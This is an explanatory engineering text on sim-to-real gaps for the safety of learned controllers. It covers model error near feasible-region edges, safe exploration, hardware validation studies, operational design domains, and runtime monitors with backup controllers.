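Sensitivity screening drops variables that seem to have little effect. The simplest version changes one variable at a time, which can miss effects that appear only when variables change together. With a 40 m starting gap, the late-braking car passes at a closing speed of 5 m/s for every braking strength from 1 to 8 m/s². It also passes with braking of 8 m/s² for every closing speed up to 12 m/s. A tester who started at 5 m/s and 8 m/s² and varied one at a time would conclude that neither matters, yet the car crashes at 12 m/s with braking of 1 m/s². Testers should therefore vary several conditions together when screening, and check the dropped variables with random tests of the full problem.

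Reduced models replace many variables with a few. One problem set in the 2025 competition uses a taxiing controller that steers from camera images. Its designers put a second network in front of the controller to generate the images from four numbers: the aircraft's position across the taxiway, its heading and two numbers that describe the surroundings. The combined network has about 203,000 parameters but only four inputs, and six of the seven tools solved all 60 questions. The answers cover only images that the second network can generate, which might not include, for example, a wing's shadow across the taxiway.

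The same applies to a reduced plant. In the quadrotor stability problems, a small ReLU network replaces the equations of motion so that verifiers don't have to handle sines and cosines. The proofs hold for the original equations only if someone also bounds the difference between the two models throughout the region and shows that V still decreases despite that difference.

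## Does a region estimated in simulation hold in deployment?

A feasible region estimated in simulation applies to the simulated plant. The real plant always differs somewhat, so its feasible region differs too. The dangerous conditions are those in which the controller passes in simulation but fails on the real plant.

### Why model error matters most at the edge

For the plant x⁺ = 2x + u from the section on impossible conditions, a 4% error in the model can reverse the outcome near the edge of the feasible region but makes no difference well inside it. The state must stay between −1 and 1 and the command between −0.5 and 0.5, so the best controller is safe from any start between −0.5 and 0.5. If the real actuator reaches only 0.48, the state still gets from 0.3 to zero in two steps. From 0.49, the simulated state gets to zero in six steps, while the real one grows to 0.50, 0.52, 0.56,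 0.64, 0.80 and then 1.12, which is outside the limit.

Antonakis and Kraïem explain in *Reinforcement-learning-inspired Autonomous Flight Envelope Protection* why aircraft are hard to model outside normal flight. Test flights in those conditions are often unsafe, so engineers have the least data there. A stalled aircraft may behave in ways that never appear in normal flight, and linear approximations miss the effects that matter most.

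Tuning a simulator to real data may not make it more accurate at the edge of the feasible region. In *Simulator Adaptation for Sim-to-Real Learning of Legged Locomotion via Proprioceptive Distribution Matching*, Dao and Fern (2026) adjusted a simulator of a four-legged robot using less than five minutes of hardware data. Small differences between a real and a simulated run soon grow large, so Dao and Fern compared the overall distributions of joint positions, joint speeds and commands instead of matching the runs moment by moment. After further training in the adjusted simulator, the real robot drifted much less. But the method is designed to make the simulator accurate only around the states the policy visits. A robot that walks well produces little data about near-falls, so a better match in ordinary walking doesn't show that the simulator places the edge of the region correctly.

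### The usual gaps

The table shows how some common modelling errors affect the braking example, with a 40 m gap, braking of 3 m/s² and a controller that brakes immediately.

| Gap between simulator and car | Highest safe closing speed |
|---|---|
| None | 15.5 m/s |
| Delay: braking starts 0.2 seconds late | 14.9 m/s |
| Actuator limits: the brakes take 0.5 seconds to build up to full force | 14.8 m/s |
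| Contact or wear: the tyres grip 10% less than in the model | 14.7 m/s |
| Sensing: the true gap is 2 m shorter than the reading | 15.1 m/s |
| All four | 13.2 m/s |

Each error lowers the limit by 5% or less, but together they lower it by 15%. A car approved for 15 m/s in simulation would crash at that speed.

Robots have similar problems. *AGILE* (2026), a workflow for training humanoid robots, lists inaccurate models of motors and contact among the main causes of failure during development. Some policies also commanded motions that the real motors couldn't follow. Cameras are another source of error. In the simulated tests of *RoboLab* (2026), policies for robot arms were highly sensitive to shifts in the wrist camera's position.

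Domain randomisation may not protect a controller against an effect that the simulator leaves out. *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection* (2026) gave a simulated humanoid joint stiffness that was absent in training. Under a policy trained with domain randomisation, the robot stopped moving forward. The paper's own method, which disturbs the joint torques during training, kept the robot walking, but at 0.36 m/s, 55% off the commanded speed.

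### How an error bound shrinks an inner estimate

Suppose the simulator's prediction of the next state is wrong by at most ε, and the simulated closed loop can stretch the difference between two states by at most a factor L per step. After k steps from the same start, the real state is within

ε(1 + L + L² + … + Lᵏ⁻¹)

of the simulated one. If the safety margin changes no faster than the state, a run that passes in simulation by more than this amount also passes in reality. The inner estimate then keeps only those runs, and it loses conditions near the edge first because their margins are smallest.

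For ε = 0.001 and 50 steps, the bound is 0.01 when L = 0.9, 0.05 when L = 1, and 1.16 when L = 1.1. In a loop that amplifies differences, a small error per step can therefore grow beyond any realistic margin.

Computing an invariant set avoids this accumulation because the error is modeled as a new disturbance at each step. In the plant x⁺ = 2x + u, an error of up to ε shrinks the safe interval from |x| ≤ 0.5 to |x| ≤ 0.5 − ε. At the upper edge, the plant doubles the state to 1 − 2ε, the strongest command subtracts 0.5, and the worst error adds ε, returning the state to 0.5 − ε.

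Both calculations need a valid ε. But the model's error can be measured only in states the system has visited, and a system that must never fail can't visit every state.

### The feasible zone and the model limit each other

*On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* studies how far a system can enlarge its known safe region by collecting data on the real plant without breaking a rule. It starts with an uncertain model, which gives each state-command pair a set of possible next states that must include the true one. A feasible zone is a set of state-command pairs where every state obeys the rules and every possible next state also has a command in the zone. Choosing commands from the zone therefore keeps the system safe whichever possible next state occurs.

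The method alternates between two steps:

1. Compute the largest feasible zone that the current model allows.
2. Collect data throughout that zone, then remove every possible next state that the data rule out.

Data from inside the zone can improve the model outside it only if the plant's behaviour changes gradually. The paper assumes a limit L on how fast the next state can change as the state and command change. Suppose a measured pair leads to a next state of 0.30, and the zone contains every state from 0 to 0.48. If L is 1.73, a pair at a distance of 0.1 must lead to a state between 0.127 and 0.473, so it can be added to the zone. If the engineer can only justify L = 2, the range extends to 0.50, past the zone's edge, and the pair cannot be added.

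A more accurate model allows a larger zone, which provides more data. The paper proves that the zone never shrinks and the model never becomes less certain. With finitely many states and commands, the process eventually reaches an equilibrium, where neither can improve the other. The final zone may still be smaller than the true maximum, because the remaining uncertainty is in places where collecting data might be unsafe.

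In simulated tests with no violations, the final zone covered all of the true maximum zone for a mass pushed along a line, 96% for a unicycle avoiding an obstacle, and 52% for a pendulum. The pendulum result may reflect a real limit on safe exploration, or it may come from the algorithm. Finding every next state that the data rule out is NP-hard, so the algorithm removes only some of them.

The results depended heavily on the starting assumptions. For the mass, where the true L is 1.73, assuming 1.90 still gave full coverage, but assuming 2.00 gave about 1%. For the pendulum, enlarging the initial error radius from 3 to 4 grid units cut coverage from 52% to 10%. An engineer who chooses a cautious L may therefore learn almost nothing, but choosing one below the true value loses the guarantee.

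The experiments used small grids with two or three state variables, and the computing time can grow with the cube of the number of state-command pairs. Exploration also tends to stay in the connected piece of the region where it starts. In the overtaking example from the second section, a car that learned only from safe braking might never discover that overtaking works at higher speeds.

### Predictions checked on real robots

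Few hardware studies locate the edge of a region directly, but Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Robustness Assessment*, come close. They trained an attacker to topple ANYmal, a four-legged robot, by choosing its movement commands and adding errors to its orientation readings. The controller came from a team that had won an underground robotics competition. In simulation, the attack failed with errors of up to 2° but succeeded with errors of up to 3°. The same happened on the real robot, although the researchers stopped the robot before it hit the ground. Such errors are realistic, since the robot's orientation estimate was sometimes off by almost 3° on a flat indoor floor.

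The agreement is good, but it covers only one attack on flat ground. Shi and colleagues could not reproduce the simulated pushes accurately enough to test them on hardware. In simulation, neither the false readings alone nor the commands alone could topple the robot, so testing them one at a time would have missed the failure.

In *Predictive Red Teaming*, Majumdar, Sharma and colleagues (2025) used edited camera images instead of simulation to predict the conditions in which a robot's policy would perform poorly. They used an image editor to change real camera images to show, for example, blue lighting or a person near the table. They then measured how far the policy's internal representation of each edited image was from those of its training images. They set a distance threshold so that the share of unedited images above it matched the policy's normal failure rate. The predicted failure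 rate was the share of edited images above that threshold.

The researchers tested two grasping policies in twelve changed conditions, with at least 20 real attempts per policy and condition. Both policies normally succeeded about 65% of the time. Raising or lowering the table by a few centimetres cut one policy's success rate to about 10%, while a person standing close by had almost no effect. The program predicted this difference. The rank correlation between predicted and real success rates (1 means identical order) was 0.8 for one policy and 0.7 for the other, with average errors of 10 and 19 percentage points respectively. With 20 attempts, a measured success rate near 50% has a standard error of 11 points, so part of the disagreement is noise.

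The method can't detect a change that isn't visible in the image, such as an increase in an object's weight. Its lighting edits also left shadows unchanged, and a shadow caused the sharp drop in success in NASA's taxiing tests.

In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, Choromanski, Devin and colleagues (2025) simulated whole runs with a video model that generates the camera images expected after each robot movement. They compared its predictions with over 1,600 real trials of eight policies. They also tested the best policy under four kinds of change, which were a new background, small distracting objects, large distracting objects, and a new object to move. The model correctly predicted that the new object would lower the success rate most. Predicted and real success rates across the four changes had a correlation of 0.86, but with so few points, unrelated numbers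 would have a correlation at least that high about 7% of the time.

Runs in the video model also showed unsafe behaviour. In one scene the robot touched a person's hand while reaching for a block, and in another it closed a laptop that had scissors lying on it. Both behaviours recurred when the scenes were set up with real props. But the model simulates contact with small objects poorly, and objects sometimes appear from nowhere in its videos. Each run also lasts only eight seconds.

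Most newer studies check whether a simulator ranks policies correctly. *DREAM* (2026) tested three policies on two tasks in a simulated reconstruction of the robot's workspace, and the ranking matched the real one on both tasks. *RoboLab* matched the real ranking of four policies. A random ranking would be correct one time in six for three policies and one time in 24 for four. *AnyRank* (2026) reports much less consistent results, with correlations between simulated and real performance ranging from 0.997 to −0.55 across six experiments. It describes existing simulators and video models as weak predictors when starting conditions are numerous and diverse, as they usually are within a feasible region.

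A correct ranking doesn't show where a policy fails. In *DREAM*, simulated success was 7 to 14 points below real success in all but one case, but a simulator that underestimates success on average can still predict success under a particular condition where the policy fails in reality. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) uses a more relevant measure for robot policies that follow spoken or written instructions. It compares success rates separately for changes in appearance, layout, language and behaviour to check whether the simulator reproduces the real pattern of failures.

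### From an estimate to an operating limit

To serve as an operational design domain, an inner estimate needs a margin for model error and must use quantities that are measurable during operation. The late-braking car is safe up to 12.2 m/s on packed snow and 20 m/s on a dry road, but few drivers know the friction coefficient of the road ahead. If the domain includes ice and the car can't detect it, the limit has to be 7.1 m/s on every road, because that is the limit on ice. If the manufacturer excludes freezing weather and can show that braking deceleration is at least 5 m/s² in all other conditions, the limit rises to 15.8 m/s.

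Aircraft makers already work this way. According to Antonakis and Kraïem, they set limits on quantities such as airspeed, bank angle and angle of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air). Engineers derive the limits from test data, then tune software that keeps the aircraft within them. The process is slow and expensive, and cautious assumptions often shrink the permitted range.

ISO 34503, published in 2023, gives makers of automated vehicles a common way to describe a domain. It covers scenery (such as road types), environmental conditions (such as rain) and dynamic elements (such as traffic). It does not set how much testing is needed. Like other ISO standards, it is voluntary unless a law or contract requires it.

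In the second version of its machine learning guidance, published in 2024, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) asks companies to define the operational design domain of the learned component, show that their data cover it, and monitor whether inputs stay inside it during operation. The guidance is a non-binding concept paper. The standards bodies SAE and EUROCAE are responsible for ARP6983/ED-324, a joint standard on developing aircraft systems that use machine learning. Such a standard has no legal force by itself, but a regulator can accept it as a way of meeting its rules.

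### When the backup controller must take over

A monitor checks whether the system is about to leave the conditions it can handle and, if so, hands control to a simpler backup controller. The monitor has to act while the backup can still succeed, which may be well before anything looks wrong.

Suppose the late-braking controller is a network, and the backup brakes fully as soon as it takes over. If the switch takes τ seconds, the car covers vτ metres of the gap before it starts to slow down. The monitor must therefore trigger while the gap is at least

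v²/(2a) + vτ.

At 14 m/s on packed snow, the car needs 32.7 m to match the speed of the car in front. A delay of 0.5 seconds adds 7 m, so the monitor has to trigger before the gap falls below 39.7 m. If the gap starts at 40 m, the monitor has about 0.02 seconds to trigger. A monitor that checks only every 0.1 seconds can trigger too late, so the checking interval has to count as part of the delay. A monitor that triggered only if the network failed to brake at 25 m would be too late even with no delay.

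| Surface | Network alone | Backup with no delay | Backup with a 0.5-second delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ice (1 m/s²) | 7.1 m/s | 8.9 m/s | 8.5 m/s |
| Packed snow (3 m/s²) | 12.2 m/s | 15.5 m/s | 14.1 m/s |
| Dry road (8 m/s²) | 20 m/s | 25.3 m/s | 21.6 m/s |

The delay has the largest effect on a dry road because the car is travelling faster. If the delay exceeds 0.75 seconds, the backup no longer raises the limit there, since a car at 20 m/s covers 15 m in that time and the network would already be braking by then.

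The monitor also needs a safe value for braking deceleration. At 14 m/s, a monitor set for 8 m/s² triggers at a gap of 19.3 m, which is far too late on packed snow. A monitor always set for ice triggers at 105 m and will keep interrupting normal driving on dry roads. If the controller is deployed in a narrower range of road conditions, the monitor can interrupt less often.

Some monitors detect unfamiliar conditions instead of using a fixed limit. Antonakis and Kraïem train a network on data from normal flight to predict an aircraft's motion, and estimate each prediction's uncertainty. Their controller steers away from states where this uncertainty exceeds ten times its level in the training data. They tested this method, which doesn't require explicit limits, on a flight simulator. However, a controller can also fail in familiar conditions. The failing interval of the three-neuron loop lies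 between safe states, so a monitor trained on data from the whole range would not flag it as unfamiliar.

### When to estimate the region again

Retraining changes the controller, so it can change any part of the feasible region. Majumdar and colleagues retrained a policy with extra data from three difficult conditions, and its success rate also rose two- to fivefold under changed lighting and backgrounds, for which they had collected no new data. Retraining could also make a policy worse in conditions it wasn't meant to affect, so test results from before retraining don't carry over, even for conditions unrelated to the new data.

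New hardware, such as a heavier battery, different tyres or a remounted camera, changes the plant and can move the region's boundary. A software update that adds delay can also move it. If only the frequency of known conditions changes, the region stays the same, but its statistical bounds may no longer hold.

Ageing is gradual, so engineers can plan for it. If new brakes provide 3 m/s² and engineers estimate the region assuming only 2.7 m/s², the estimate remains valid until braking falls below 2.7 m/s², provided nothing else changes. They can use 2.7 m/s² as a maintenance limit and test the brakes regularly to see when to replace parts or estimate the region again.

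A backup controller can reduce this work. If the safety argument relies only on the monitor and the backup, and the monitor can override any command in time, engineers can retrain the network without recalculating the safe limits. They still have to check how often the new network triggers the backup. Worn brakes or a slower sensor also affect the backup, so engineers have to recalculate the point at which the backup takes over after either change.
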